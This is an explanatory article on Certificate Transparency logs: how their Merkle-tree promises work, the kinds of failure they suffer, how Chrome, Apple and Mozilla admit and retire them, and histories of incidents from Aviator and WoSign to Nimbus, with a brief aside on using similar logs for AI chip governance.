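# Certificate Transparency logs: how they fail, how they lose browser trust, and who runs them

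## What a certificate log promises, and the ways it can break the promise

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public, append-only logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Three Google engineers designed it after an attack on a Dutch company in 2011. Their specification, Laurie, Langley and Kasper's *Certificate Transparency* (2013), is still one of the two standards against which Apple and Google test logs. Companies and non-profits run the logs, and browser makers decide which ones to accept. Andrew Ayer, who runs the log-checking service Cert Spotter, lists 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025 in his talk *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*. Sixteen were fatal, meaning that browsers then retired the log and stopped accepting its new receipts.

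A certificate is a signed file that ties a domain name, such as example.org, to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a name, signs it. Nearly every CA can sign for nearly any name on the web, so each one is a single point of failure for all the others, as the security blog Educated Guesswork points out in *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I*. An attacker who has a false certificate for a site and controls part of the network between the site and its visitors can pose as the site without triggering a warning.

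In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates, according to *Black Tulip* (2012), a report by the security firm Fox-IT. For weeks, somebody used one of them, for google.com, to attack about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

Before CT, domain owners had no list to search for wrongly issued certificates. CT lets owners find these certificates, though it does not stop a CA from signing them. Browsers enforce this by rejecting certificates that come without proof of submission to a log.

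### How one certificate gets into a log

Suppose the owner of example.org asks a CA for a certificate. The CA checks that the applicant controls the name, then drafts and signs a precertificate, which has the contents of the final certificate plus a "poison" field that makes any browser reject it. Under the 2013 specification, a CA that wrongly signs a precertificate is as much at fault as one that wrongly signs the certificate itself. The CA then submits the precertificate to several logs, along with the chain of certificates that links it to a CA the log accepts. Logs must reject anything without such a chain, because otherwise anyone could flood them with junk.

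Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a receipt that contains the log's identity, the time, and the log's signature over the contents of the precertificate. The log has usually not recorded the certificate yet, so the SCT is also a promise to add it to the log's public record within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay (MMD). Apple allows an MMD of at most 24 hours for logs with the 2013 interface and one minute for the newer static logs, which publish their record as fixed files. The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate and gives it to the owner of example.org.

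The designers of Certificate Transparency let a log issue a receipt that promises to publish a certificate later, because waiting for publication would slow down issuance. The second part of Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* considers the alternative, in which the CA waits until the certificate is in the published record. With one publication a day, a site would wait twelve hours on average for a certificate that it now gets in seconds. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) formally replaced the 2013 specification, but as of 2023 Educated Guesswork knew of nobody who had implemented it.

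Before the deadline, the log adds the certificate to its record, a data structure called a Merkle tree, and issues a new signed tree head (STH). The STH contains a timestamp, the number of entries, and the root hash, a 32-byte number the log computes from all the entries.

When somebody visits example.org, the browser receives the certificate with the SCTs inside it. It verifies the CA's signature, verifies each SCT against the public key of the log that issued it, and rejects any SCT dated in the future. Chrome requires SCTs from at least two logs. The browser doesn't check the log's tree during the connection, so it has the log's promise to include the certificate but no evidence that the log kept it. A dishonest CA working with enough dishonest logs could therefore get a false certificate accepted and never publish it. Chrome later checks a small sample of the SCTs its users encounter.

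Monitors do the remaining work. A monitor is a service that fetches the current STH, verifies the signature, downloads every entry in the log, computes the root hash itself and compares the result with the signed one. When the next STH appears, it does the same with the new entries. It also searches the entries for names that its customers own, so that the owner of example.org hears about a certificate nobody there requested and can ask the CA to revoke it. The scheme depends on somebody having set up this search properly. Rasmus Dahlberg, who works on transparency logs, writes in a mailing-list post, *Follow up from weekly meet*, that this is harder than it sounds. He gives the example of an unexpected certificate for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company Cloudflare.

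### A tree of four certificates

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short number of fixed length. Logs use one called SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output, or two different inputs that give the same output.

Take a log with four certificates, C1 to C4. The log hashes each certificate to get a leaf hash, L1 to L4. It hashes the leaf hashes in pairs to get P and Q, and it hashes P and Q together to get the root, R:

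```
              R
           /     \
         P         Q
       /   \     /   \
      L1   L2   L3   L4
      |    |    |    |
      C1   C2   C3   C4

L1 = SHA-256(0x00 || C1),  and likewise L2, L3, L4
P  = SHA-256(0x01 || L1 || L2)
Q  = SHA-256(0x01 || L3 || L4)
R  = SHA-256(0x01 || P || Q)
```

The sign || means "followed by". The extra byte at the front differs between leaves and inner nodes, so that nobody can pass off an inner node as a certificate.

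Real SHA-256 values run to 64 hexadecimal digits, so a toy rule shows the arithmetic better. Let the leaf hashes be numbers below 97, and let the rule for combining x and y be: compute 3x + 7y and keep the remainder after division by 97. With leaf hashes 17, 42, 63 and 88:

```
P = 3*17 + 7*42 = 345  ->  54
Q = 3*63 + 7*88 = 805  ->  29
R = 3*54 + 7*29 = 365  ->  74
```

The log signs an STH for four entries with root 74.

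Anyone can check whether C3 is in the log without downloading the rest. The log supplies an inclusion proof, the hashes needed to compute the root from C3, which here are L4 = 88 and P = 54. The checker hashes C3 to get 63, combines 63 with 88 to get 29, combines 54 with 29 to get 74, and compares that with the signed root. The proof stays short as the log grows, because each additional level doubles the number of certificates the tree can hold and adds only one hash to the proof. A log with 65 million entries needs at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

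If L3 changes from 63 to 62, Q becomes 26 and the root becomes 53. Under the toy rule, a cheat could hide this by also changing L4 to 33, which brings Q back to 29 and the root back to 74. With SHA-256, nobody can find such substitute values, so a signed root fixes every entry beneath it and the order of the entries.

The same structure lets a log prove that it has only added entries. When the log grows from four entries to seven, the new root is the hash of the old root, R, together with a single value, S, that covers the three new entries. The log provides S as a consistency proof. A monitor combines the old root, 74, with S and checks that the result matches the new root. If the log had altered any of the first four entries in the meantime, the result would not match.

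The same checks apply just as strictly to an honest log that makes a mistake. Suppose the log correctly computes L3 as 63, but a memory error flips one bit, changing it to 62, before the log builds the tree. The log then signs an STH for four entries with root 53, but every monitor that downloads the four certificates computes a root of 74.

The operator has no good way to fix this. It could try to replace C3 with something whose hash is 62, but with SHA-256 nobody can find such a thing. It could sign a second STH for four entries with the correct root, 74, but the two STHs would contradict each other, which is the evidence monitors look for in a log that cheats. Or it could add more certificates. If the larger tree builds on 53, no set of downloaded entries will ever reproduce its roots, and if it builds on 74, no consistency proof can link it to the STH already published. Monitors could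 agree to make an exception for the one bad entry, but they would have to trust the operator's account of what happened, which the tree is meant to make unnecessary.

This happened to a log called Yeti 2022 in June 2021. Cert Spotter raised an alert that the first 65,569,149 entries did not produce the root in the log's STH. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), Ayer recounts tracing the fault to a single entry by flipping the bits of its correct hash one at a time until he found a version that fitted the tree. The hash in the tree differed from the correct one by a single bit. The log never accepted another certificate.

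### Seven kinds of failure

Ayer's list sorts the failures into seven kinds. Some break a cryptographic promise, meaning that the log's signatures no longer match the record or no longer prove anything. Others break only a service rule, such as a deadline or an uptime target. Chrome divides its standards a little differently. In *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (2025), Mustafa Emre Acer of Google sums them up as "99% Availability" and "100% Correctness", and he puts the merge deadline under correctness, along with the consistency of the record.

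| Failure | What happens | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt never honoured | The log signs an SCT and never adds the certificate | Cryptographic promise |
| Missed MMD | The log adds the certificate, but after the deadline | Service rule |
| Inconsistent STHs | The log signs two STHs that no single append-only record can satisfy | Cryptographic promise |
| Entry that does not match its hash | The certificate on offer does not produce the leaf hash beneath the signed root | Cryptographic promise |
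| Lost data | The operator permanently loses entries that the log had accepted | Cryptographic promise |
| Long outage | For days, monitors cannot read the log or CAs cannot submit to it | Service rule |
| Exposed signing key | An outsider gains the means to sign as the log | Cryptographic promise, since signatures stop being evidence |

A missed MMD is a borderline case. The 2013 specification treats it the same as an SCT that the log never honours, since in both cases the log failed to add a certificate in time. An SCT dated Monday noon and an STH dated Wednesday whose tree lacks the certificate can prove that the log is late, but until the certificate appears, nobody outside can tell whether it is delayed or lost. Once the log catches up, its signatures and entries are consistent again and nothing stays hidden. The delay still does harm, because the MMD is meant to limit how long a false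 certificate can be used before its victim has a chance to see it.

Outages raise a similar doubt, although an offline log has signed nothing false and a 99 per cent availability target allows about seven hours of downtime a month. Under the 2013 specification, monitors should treat entries that stay unavailable for an extended period as misbehaviour. The reason is clear when a log keeps issuing receipts that nobody can check. Ayer (2025) reported two such logs in *Wyvern 2025h2 and Sphinx 2025h2 get-entries outage*. Most requests to download entries had failed for at least a day while the logs kept accepting submissions, and tens of millions of receipts covered certificates that monitors could not read.

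Inconsistent STHs are the easiest failure to prove but can be among the hardest to notice. A dishonest log could show one version of its record to a site's visitors and another to the site's owner. Each would have a properly signed STH and a matching tree, so nobody would discover the fraud until someone compared the two STHs. The comparison would prove the fraud because the log signed both.

If a log loses data, the outcome depends on whether anyone kept a complete copy. The signed root still commits the log to its old contents, so a monitor with a full download can show what they were by showing that its copy hashes to the root. If nobody has a full copy, no one can recover the missing certificates, and the log can never fulfill the promises in its receipts for them.

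A log's signing key can be exposed even if its record has no faults. The thief can then sign receipts for certificates that no log ever saw, or sign a second STH. *SoK*, a survey of transparency logs (Hicks, 2023), lists as a proven property of CT that nobody can frame an honest log for misbehaviour, but this holds only while the key stays secret. After that, an STH forged by a thief looks the same as one the operator signed dishonestly, and the operator can blame the thief for either.

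This record matters to AI safety researchers because some of them want to build hardware that acts only on signed approvals. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose chips that check signatures and mathematical proofs before running a program. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips that accept new rules only when a set of approvers, probably major states, has signed them. They worry that one approver could secretly extend the life of an old, looser set of rules for its own data centres, and that the chips there could not detect that a newer set existed. A public log of approvals, like CT's logs of certificates, is one possible remedy. If the chips refused any approval without a log's receipt, the secret signature would have to appear where the other approvers could see it. *Enforcing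 Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) already uses logs in a related setting, AI services that run inside protected hardware.

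## The rules browsers set for logs, and what happens when a log is retired

Browser makers have power over logs because a CA gains nothing from a receipt that browsers ignore. Google's decisions have the widest effect because Firefox and Microsoft Edge also use Chrome's list of accepted logs. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* sets the conditions for joining and staying on that list.

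### How a log gets onto Chrome's list

A new operator opens a ticket on the public issue tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. By doing so, it declares that it is organisationally independent of every operator already on the list, and it must tell Google as soon as possible if that changes. The declaration matters because Chrome counts operators as well as logs when it checks a certificate.

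Google then tests the operator's logs before admitting them. It checks that each log follows its specification, stays available, and shows the same append-only record to everyone. It also asks the operator to accept certificates from a Google root, the Merge Delay Monitor Root, so that Google can submit its own certificates and time how long the log takes to add them. The normal testing period is 30 days, according to Ayer's blog post *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (agwa.name, 2025). The tests continue for as long as the log stays on the list.

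Each log has to be a shard, which accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, usually six months. This keeps logs from growing without limit and lets an operator shut a log down once all its certificates have expired.

Within its period, a log should accept certificates from every CA that Chrome trusts by default. Not all operators read this as a continuing duty. In the discussion that followed *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025), Pim van Pelt of the operator IPng Networks wrote that his logs had copied the list of CAs once, at the start, and that one type of software they run needed a disruptive restart to change it. Ryan Dickson replied for Chrome that operators must keep adding new CAs. Logs may still reject some certificates, such as expired ones, because otherwise someone could swamp a log with every expired certificate on the web.

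Since April 2025, Google has accepted static logs as well as RFC 6962 logs, which use the 2013 interface. It requires static logs to meet a one-minute MMD, as Apple does. Operators that already ran RFC 6962 logs had to keep running them while static logs were still unproven.

The availability rule applies to each of a log's endpoints, which are addresses that each answer one type of request, such as for the latest tree head or for a set of entries. For years Google measured only the tree-head endpoint, so a log could pass while monitors were unable to download a single certificate. Ibarra Lopez (2023), in *Announcing new availability monitoring and requirements for logs trusted by Chrome*, announced that every endpoint would have to reach 99 per cent, with a temporary exception for one that many operators do not support. The change took effect on 31 March 2024, and Google Chrome calculates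 the figure over 90 days. One per cent of 90 days is 21.6 hours, so a single day's outage on one endpoint puts a log in breach even if everything else worked.

Google expects log operators to detect problems through their own monitoring, fix them promptly, and keep a public mailing list informed. According to Acer, Chrome security engineers take turns handling incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours. The engineer in charge checks the log, checks whether Google's own monitoring is at fault, and may contact the operator. Discussion then moves to the mailing list. Before retiring a log, the team works out what the removal would break.

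In October 2025 Google revised the parts of the policy that deal with incidents. DeBlasio (2025), in *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*, wrote that the new text gives operators some insight into how Google's team judges an incident's severity and is likely to respond, and that it would apply only to later events. The policy still allows Google to remove a log "at any time, and for any reason".

### From Pending to Rejected

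A log on its way through Chrome's system is always in one of six states, which Google Chrome defines as follows.

| State | What has happened | Do the log's receipts count in Chrome? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The operator has applied and Google is testing the log | No |
| Qualified | The log passed, and Google has added it to the list | Yes, in copies of Chrome with a recent list |
| Usable | Every copy of Chrome that still enforces CT now recognises the log | Yes |
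| ReadOnly | The log issues no new receipts, but the operator keeps its record online | Yes |
| Retired | Google no longer relies on the log for new receipts | In part: receipts inside certificates count towards the total if they predate the retirement |
| Rejected | The log failed its initial tests, or all its certificates have expired | No |

Chrome itself treats Qualified, Usable and ReadOnly logs alike, and "in good standing" will serve here for all three.

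A log in good standing becomes Retired after serious or sustained breaches, or when its operator stops running it. Google says it cannot tell accidental faults from deliberate ones, so it treats them all as deliberate. The operator of a Retired log has no further duties for it, and Google encourages the operator to switch it off and securely delete the signing key.

Rejected is an ordinary final state for most logs, though it sounds harsher than Retired. Google Chrome moves a shard to Rejected after its expiry period ends, when no valid certificate should still depend on it. Google keeps a private record of rejected logs so that no operator can reuse an old key for a new log. Google stopped announcing these moves in July 2025 because they had become so routine, as DeBlasio (2025) explained in *Discontinuing Qualified/Rejected log announcements*. It still announces retirements.

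Chrome distinguishes Qualified logs from Usable ones so that CAs know when they can rely on a new log, and the distinction depends on a 70-day timer. Google publishes a new list of logs every day, and copies of Chrome download it. A laptop last used in August has no record of a log added in October, and would otherwise reject a certificate that relied on it. To prevent this, Chrome stops enforcing CT if its newest list is more than 70 days old. Seventy days after Google adds a log, every copy of Chrome therefore either recognises it or has stopped enforcing CT, so a CA can use the log without the risk that an outdated copy will reject its certificates.

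The drawback is that a badly outdated Chrome accepts certificates with no receipts. An attacker could turn off the check by blocking a browser's updates for ten weeks. In a reply to Tong (2026), *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*, Bailey Basile wrote that Apple's devices also stop enforcing CT after 60 days without confirming that they have the latest version.

### How many receipts a certificate needs

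The conditions for certificates are in a separate document, Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*. For a certificate with its receipts inside it, which is how nearly all sites do it, Chrome requires:

- at least one receipt from a log that is in good standing when the browser checks;
- receipts from at least two different logs if the certificate is valid for 180 days or less, and from at least three if it is valid for longer, with earlier receipts from Retired logs included in the count;
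- at least two different operators among those logs.

Until 2022, one of the logs also had to be Google's. In December 2025, at least one receipt still had to come from an RFC 6962 log. Google had by then proposed dropping this requirement, but such rules can change slowly. Google Chrome's *Discussion* (2025) estimated that, because of Chrome's release schedule and the timeout, the earliest safe date was mid-March 2026 even if Google updated the browser in November 2025.

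A site can also send receipts separately during connection setup. At least two of them must then come from logs in good standing, because the site can replace them without getting a new certificate.

For example, a 90-day certificate for example.org might be issued on 1 March with receipts from logs A and B, which different organisations run. If Google retires log A on 1 April, the site keeps working in Chrome and its owner doesn't need to do anything. Log B is still in good standing, and log A's receipt still counts because it predates the retirement, so Chrome counts two receipts from two operators.

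On 1 May Google retires log B as well. Chrome still counts two receipts and two operators, but neither log is in good standing, so it rejects the certificate 29 days before it expires. Visitors get an error page until the owner installs a new certificate.

A certificate valid for 300 days would have had a third receipt and could still have worked after both retirements. If Google had moved log A straight to Rejected on 1 April, the 90-day certificate would have failed that day, because one usable receipt is too few.

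For certificates issued after 1 April, a new receipt from log A doesn't count, and the CA must use another log. However, Chrome still accepts a certificate whose logging began just before a retirement and ended just after it, because Chrome compares the retirement time with the time of the earliest receipt in the certificate.

### Who else can expel a log

Apple keeps its own list of logs, and operators apply by email to join it. Apple requires 99 per cent uptime, as measured by Apple, and holds a new log in the Qualified state for at least 74 days before calling it Usable. Apple can retire a log at any time at its own discretion.

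Apple, like Google, requires a certificate's receipts to come from at least two log operators, though it words the rule differently. In *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*, Clint Wilson (2021) announced that certificates valid for up to 180 days would need two receipts, with only one counted per operator, and longer-lived certificates would need three, with at most two counted per operator. Wilson added that Apple would not at first enforce the operator limit by technical means, to keep certificates compatible across browsers.

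Mozilla, which makes Firefox, uses Chrome's list, sends operators to Google to apply, and requires the same numbers of receipts and operators as Chrome. It needed Google's permission to use the list. DeBlasio confirmed in February 2026, in the version of Wilson's *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* on Mozilla's mailing list, that Mozilla had asked for permission and received it. Google restricts who may build on its lists because software that uses them carelessly could make it harder to retire a log. Android has its own list but relies on Chrome's log policy. It warns that it may change the list without notice to disrupt unauthorised users.

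| | Chrome | Apple | Mozilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of logs | Its own | Its own | Chrome's, with permission |
| How operators apply | Public ticket | Email | Through Google |
| Availability | 99% on nearly every endpoint | 99%, measured by Apple | "Reliable", with no figure |
| Receipts | 2, or 3 above 180 days, from 2 operators | The same in effect | The same |
| Stops enforcing CT | After 70 days without a new list | After 60 days without confirming it is up to date | After 70 days |
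| Power to expel | At any time, for any reason | At any time, at its discretion | May disqualify any log itself |

Mozilla's policy reserves this power, but Mozilla has not yet used it. Apple used its own in May 2020, after DigiCert reported that somebody might have stolen the signing key of its Log Server 2. Apple retired the log in its own list, with the same cut-off time as Google. The Russian company Yandex sets separate conditions for its browser in its *Certificate Transparency policy*.

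Google's and Apple's log lists matter most, because CAs want certificates that work everywhere and therefore need logs that are Usable on both. A log that loses its place on either list is of little use for new certificates.

### Whether a failed log does any harm

Ayer argued in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* that log failures do not harm web users. He published it in July 2021, after a flipped bit had destroyed the Yeti 2022 log, and wrote that seven earlier logs had failed without affecting users. This is because, under the certificate rule, a certificate still has a receipt from a log in good standing if one log fails, and the failed log's old receipt still counts towards the total. Longer-lived certificates carry more receipts because their logs have more time to fail.

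Ayer conceded that all of a certificate's logs might fail. The site would then have to replace its certificate early, but sites already have to do that for more common reasons. Browsers sometimes stop trusting a whole CA, and CAs sometimes have to revoke large numbers of faulty certificates, in some cases all their active ones. Ayer thought the web's slowness in replacing certificates was the bigger problem, and the one to fix.

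Less than a year later, some sites did break. In spring 2022 Google retired several of its own older logs, which predated shards, and then learned that some certificates no longer met Chrome's policy and that visitors were seeing errors. DeBlasio (2022), in *Temporary rollback of recent Google log retirements*, announced that Chrome was moving the logs back to ReadOnly, which its own rules did not allow for a Retired log. He did not say how many certificates were affected. The logs had not failed, and Google had planned the retirement. Ayer's argument holds well when one log is retired at a time, but this episode fits the exception he had conceded, because Google retired several at once and some certificates had too little else to rely on.

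The argument is also about keeping websites online, but the partial credit that Retired logs keep is a weakness if the concern is that a false certificate could go unnoticed.

The DigiCert case of 2020 shows why Google gives that credit even to a log whose key may have been stolen. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, wrote for the Chrome team that rejecting the log outright would have made millions of certificates fail. A questioner noticed that the cut-off fell about 24 hours after the possible theft, so receipts from that day would count. O'Brien answered that the date exists so that CAs know when a log's receipts stop being good enough for new certificates, and has nothing to do with whether Google trusted the key. The other receipt, from a log still in good standing, protects users.

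Ayer took the same view in 2021. He thought the required total exists because careless CAs would otherwise include a single receipt and have no spare when a log failed. So if a log's key is stolen, only one other log keeps a false certificate carrying the stolen log's receipt from staying secret.

In January 2022, after DigiCert closed another of its logs, CT1, Ayer described how that one log could fail too. DigiCert switched CT1 off on 4 January, but Google did not retire it until 24 January, so Chrome treated it as a log in good standing for 20 days after it was supposed to be offline. When CT1 briefly came back on 11 January, its tree had grown by 1,780 entries, all dated 4 January. For a week, browsers had counted receipts for these certificates while no monitor could read the entries.

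Ayer's scenario, posted in the thread under O'Brien (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, has four steps:

1. Browsers have already retired log A because somebody stole its signing key.
2. Log B, which another organisation runs, announces a closing date.
3. Just before log B closes, an attacker with a false certificate submits it and gets a receipt. The log goes offline before any monitor sees the entry.
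4. The attacker forges a receipt from log A and presents the certificate with both receipts. Log B is not yet Retired, so the certificate satisfies the rule.

The thief can put any date on the forged receipt, so the log's retirement time doesn't prevent the attack. When Ayer wrote, the attack would have worked against Apple's rule but not Chrome's, which still required a receipt from a Google log. He raised it partly because Google was about to drop that requirement.

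The attack is hard to arrange because it requires a stolen key, a false certificate and a log that closes at the right moment. An operator can also easily prevent it. Alex Cohn, another participant in the thread, pointed out that a log can stop accepting certificates at least one MMD before it closes, so that every certificate it has accepted is published by then. DigiCert had not done this. Jeremy Rowley, answering for the company, said that he knew of no standard practice for closing a log. Sectigo, another operator, later took this precaution and had its logs refuse all submissions once they became ReadOnly. The precaution doesn't cover logs that fail without warning, but an attacker could hardly plan around such a failure without causing it.

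DigiCert turned CT1 back on for several days so that monitors could catch up. Google's mirror of the log still missed the extra entries, and Ayer posted a copy of them to the mailing list.

### When the lists themselves go wrong

In late 2025, certificates could stop working without any log failing. The maximum lifetime of a certificate was then 398 days, so from 29 November 2025 CAs could issue certificates that expired in 2027, and they needed logs for the first half of that year. Several were ready, but four were not Usable in every browser.

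Two of the four, Argon 2027h1 and Xenon 2027h1, belonged to Google. Adding a log to Chrome's list is still largely manual, and somebody set the testing timer for these two to 70 days instead of the usual 30. They became Qualified 40 days late. A log becomes Usable 70 days after it becomes Qualified, and that wait cannot be shortened, so they were not due to become Usable until 27 December. With the right timer, they would have been Usable on 17 November, 12 days before anyone needed them. The other two, DigiCert's Sphinx 2027h1 and Wyvern 2027h1, were missing from Apple's list. Ayer could not find out why, because Apple has no public tracker.

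CAs should have been able to handle this, since both lists give each log's state and a CA needs only to pick logs marked Usable on both. Many CAs did not check the lists. On 2 December, *Attention CAs* (Ayer, 2025) named ten CAs whose certificates relied on the four logs. Ayer withdrew TrustAsia after the company pointed out that its certificate had enough other receipts and he found a bug in his query. By 10 December his list had grown to 16 CAs, only five of which had fixed their systems. Some of the certificates failed in older copies of Chrome and Firefox, and those that depended on DigiCert's logs failed on Apple devices.

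IdenTrust (2025), one of the 16, reported that it enabled Argon 2027h1 at 17:40 on 2 December, received a customer's error report at 18:00 and removed the log at 18:48. It issued 49 certificates in those 68 minutes, 46 of them for its own internal use.

Some CAs also mishandled receipts from static logs. These receipts carry data in a field that RFC 6962 logs always left empty, and the log's signature covers that field. When copying receipts into certificates, Cybertrust Japan left the field blank and NAVER copied its contents without decoding them. In both cases the signature no longer matched, so browsers disregarded the receipts.

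CAs did not have to explain these mistakes, because a certificate that browsers reject for lack of receipts does not necessarily break the rules that bind CAs. Some customers want unlogged certificates for private systems. In the thread under *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* (Ayer, 2025), Ayer suggested treating a certificate that includes receipts but fails the browsers' rule as a breach, so that CAs would have to report the cause. Rob Stradling of Sectigo argued that wrongly copied receipts were already a breach. He had more sympathy for CAs that picked the wrong logs. He wrote that one browser maker's list did not separate Qualified from Usable logs, and that logs on another's sometimes took many months longer than expected to move from Qualified to Usable.

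According to DigiCert (2026), Google has since tightened its policy for CAs, requiring them to log every certificate for public websites from 15 June 2026. One log satisfies this requirement, but Chrome still won't accept a certificate with only one receipt.

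## Incident reports: missed deadlines, lost certificates and long outages

### Aviator and Certly

In October 2016 Aviator, one of Google's own logs, broke Chrome's rules. It had 24 hours to add each certificate to its tree and normally took about an hour and a half, but on Sunday 16 October the delay reached 26.2 hours. Google's automated monitoring raised the alarm, and five days later Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, published the log team's findings. Over six hours, a few high-volume but non-malicious clients had submitted more certificates than Aviator could put in order, and the log's flood protection did not start when the engineers expected. The engineers closed the submission endpoints, one of them for nearly five hours, so that the log could catch up, but it still missed the deadline. Based on the entry numbers in Hadfield's report, about 182,500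 of the log's 36 million certificates were added late.

All of them did get into the tree. In the discussion that followed, Ryan Sleevi, who spoke for Chrome on log policy, calculated that the delay could have hidden a false certificate for 2.2 hours longer than the rules allow. He compared this with a longer gap that browsers already tolerated. For about three and a half days after a CA revokes a certificate, a site can keep presenting an old signed statement that the certificate is valid. He still saw a case for removing the log, since a strict rule would dispel any suspicion that Chrome favoured Google.

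Most people who replied disagreed. Tom Ritter wanted to remove logs immediately only for grave faults such as a stolen key, and to give them two or three chances after poor uptime or a late merge. He thought zero tolerance would discourage organisations from running logs. Rob Stradling, who worked for the CA now called Sectigo, asked, "If Google can't comply with the CT Policy, who can?" Ben Laurie, one of CT's three designers, thought nobody could. A log that receives valid certificates faster than it can process them must either fall behind or turn some away, and he counted both as breaches. Sleevi answered that turning certificates away counts only as downtime, of which the rules allow 1 per cent.

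In November, Sleevi (2016) announced in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* that Chrome would not disqualify a log for one missed deadline. Chrome had kept trusting logs run by Venafi, DigiCert and Symantec after their own incidents. In response to the accusation of favouritism, Google's log team agreed that Aviator would stop accepting certificates on 1 December 2016. Its old receipts still counted in full, and anyone could copy the finished log and check a receipt against the log's final tree head.

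Certly, a small operator, had lost its place six months earlier with much less debate. Chrome's measurements put its log below 99 per cent availability. On 1 April Sleevi (2016), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, gave it two weeks' notice, describing the fault only as "ongoing issues". The log is the first entry in Chromium's list of disqualified logs. Sleevi later explained that the uptime rule exists partly because an operator can hide mistakes behind downtime, and partly because he did not want logs to be run as carelessly as CAs had run their revocation services.

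Also on 1 April, Sleevi (2016), in *Pending CT Log Disqualification*, rejected a log from the Chinese CA WoSign for the same reason. At the time, Chrome required one receipt from a Google log and one from another operator's log. This was a problem for Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free certificates, because no log outside Google now accepted certificates under its roots, according to a user of its forum in the thread *Certificate Transparency Logs Problem*. The shortage did little damage then, because Chrome did not require receipts for every new certificate until the end of April 2018, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*.

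### WoSign, StartCom and GDCA

WoSign and StartCom, a CA that WoSign had bought, each ran a log that issued receipts it never honoured. Browsers had also stopped trusting both companies as CAs more than a year earlier, for other reasons. Google announced its decision on 31 October 2016 (Whalley, 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*). The complaints, according to SecurityWeek (2017), were that the companies had backdated certificates to get around restrictions, issued some without authorisation, and misled browser makers about the purchase of StartCom.

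Chrome judged WoSign's logs separately from its certificates. It began accepting WoSign's second log in version 54 and stopped accepting the company's newly issued certificates in version 56, but it kept accepting the log for another year. Judging the two separately makes sense as long as somebody checks the log, since a monitor can verify a log no matter who runs it, but in this case the check came late.

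In December 2017 Google was comparing the receipts that sites present with the contents of the logs. Sleevi (2017), in *StartCom Log misbehaving*, reported that StartCom's log had never added some certificates and had added others long after the deadline. Cloudflare had been testing the log for just under three weeks, and 2 of its 2,170 submissions were missing from it. Ayer then audited every receipt inside every certificate in the public logs. He found 85 receipts that StartCom's log had not honoured and 18 that WoSign's had not.

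Sleevi thought this worse than the Aviator case because the losses formed a pattern and seemed to be continuing. Someone also appeared to have resubmitted missing certificates months later without telling anybody, so the log issued a second receipt for each and the first stayed broken. StartCom's operator closed the log to new certificates within days and promised an incident report. None had arrived by 29 January 2018, when Devon O'Brien announced in *Upcoming CT Log Removal: StartCom* (2018) that Chrome would remove the log.

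In the WoSign case, someone anonymously sent a receipt to a monitor run by Graham Edgecombe. He confirmed with two separate programs that the signature was valid and the certificate was missing from the log (Edgecombe, 2017, *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD*). The receipt was almost 15 months old. WoSign's operator, by then renamed WoTrus, reasoned that either someone had stolen its signing key or its software had a fault. It ruled out theft and concluded that the certificates must have disappeared on their way to etcd, the data store where the log queued new entries. The operator admitted that it had no direct proof, and its remedy was to install a newer version of etcd.

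Sleevi asked how the operator could rule out a stolen key if it had no records from the time. Kane York, another participant, pointed out that most of the lost receipts dated from December 2016 and January 2017, while the supposedly faulty version of etcd had been out since April 2015. If that version were to blame, he would have expected losses throughout. Outsiders had only the operator's explanation to go on, because a forged receipt and a receipt for a lost certificate are both valid signatures with no matching log entry. O'Brien wrote in *Upcoming CT Log Removal: WoSign* (2018) that the explanation gave too little detail about both the cause and the fix. Chrome stopped relying on both logs on 12 February 2018.

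Later that year Cloudflare found a fault in another log before it reached Chrome's list. The operator was GDCA, also a Chinese CA. Its log had just passed Google's tests when McMillion (2018), in *Un-incorporated SCTs from GDCA1*, reported that it had issued receipts for two certificates it had not added. GDCA traced the failure to a server restart. The log added new certificates to its tree every ten minutes, and on 16 August the two certificates arrived at 09:43, just after that minute's update. At 09:47 an administrator restarted the servers to load 525 more root certificates, and the log lost both certificates before the next update, due at 09:53.

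A restart should not have lost anything. As Pierre Phaneuf explained when he asked GDCA about its server setup, the log software normally copies each certificate to a separate store before it returns a receipt. GDCA had put the whole log on one server with SQLite, a small database that developers mostly used for testing this software. The program had a start-up option called "i_know_stand_alone_mode_can_lose_data". GDCA had first tried a cluster of servers, but its uptime was poor, and GDCA took advice that a single server might do better. Chrome refused the log in November, and GDCA withdrew a second log that had broken no rule.

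### Lost databases and slow recoveries, 2021 to 2024

According to Cloudflare's *Postmortem* (2021), a loss of data in November 2021 stopped the program that signs new tree heads for all of its Nimbus logs, and the outage lasted about 71 hours. Nimbus 2022 kept accepting and queueing certificates for the first five hours. When the queue filled, about 500,000 certificates had valid receipts but were not in the tree. The log refused all submissions for the remaining 66 hours, which inconvenienced CAs but created no new receipts to honour. Chrome's check on a sample of users' receipts, called SCT auditing, detected the failures on 11 November, as O'Brien wrote in the thread under Fayed (2021), *sustained Nimbus outage*. Ayer's list has no unhonoured receipts for 2021, so Cloudflare presumably added the queued certificates after it recovered.

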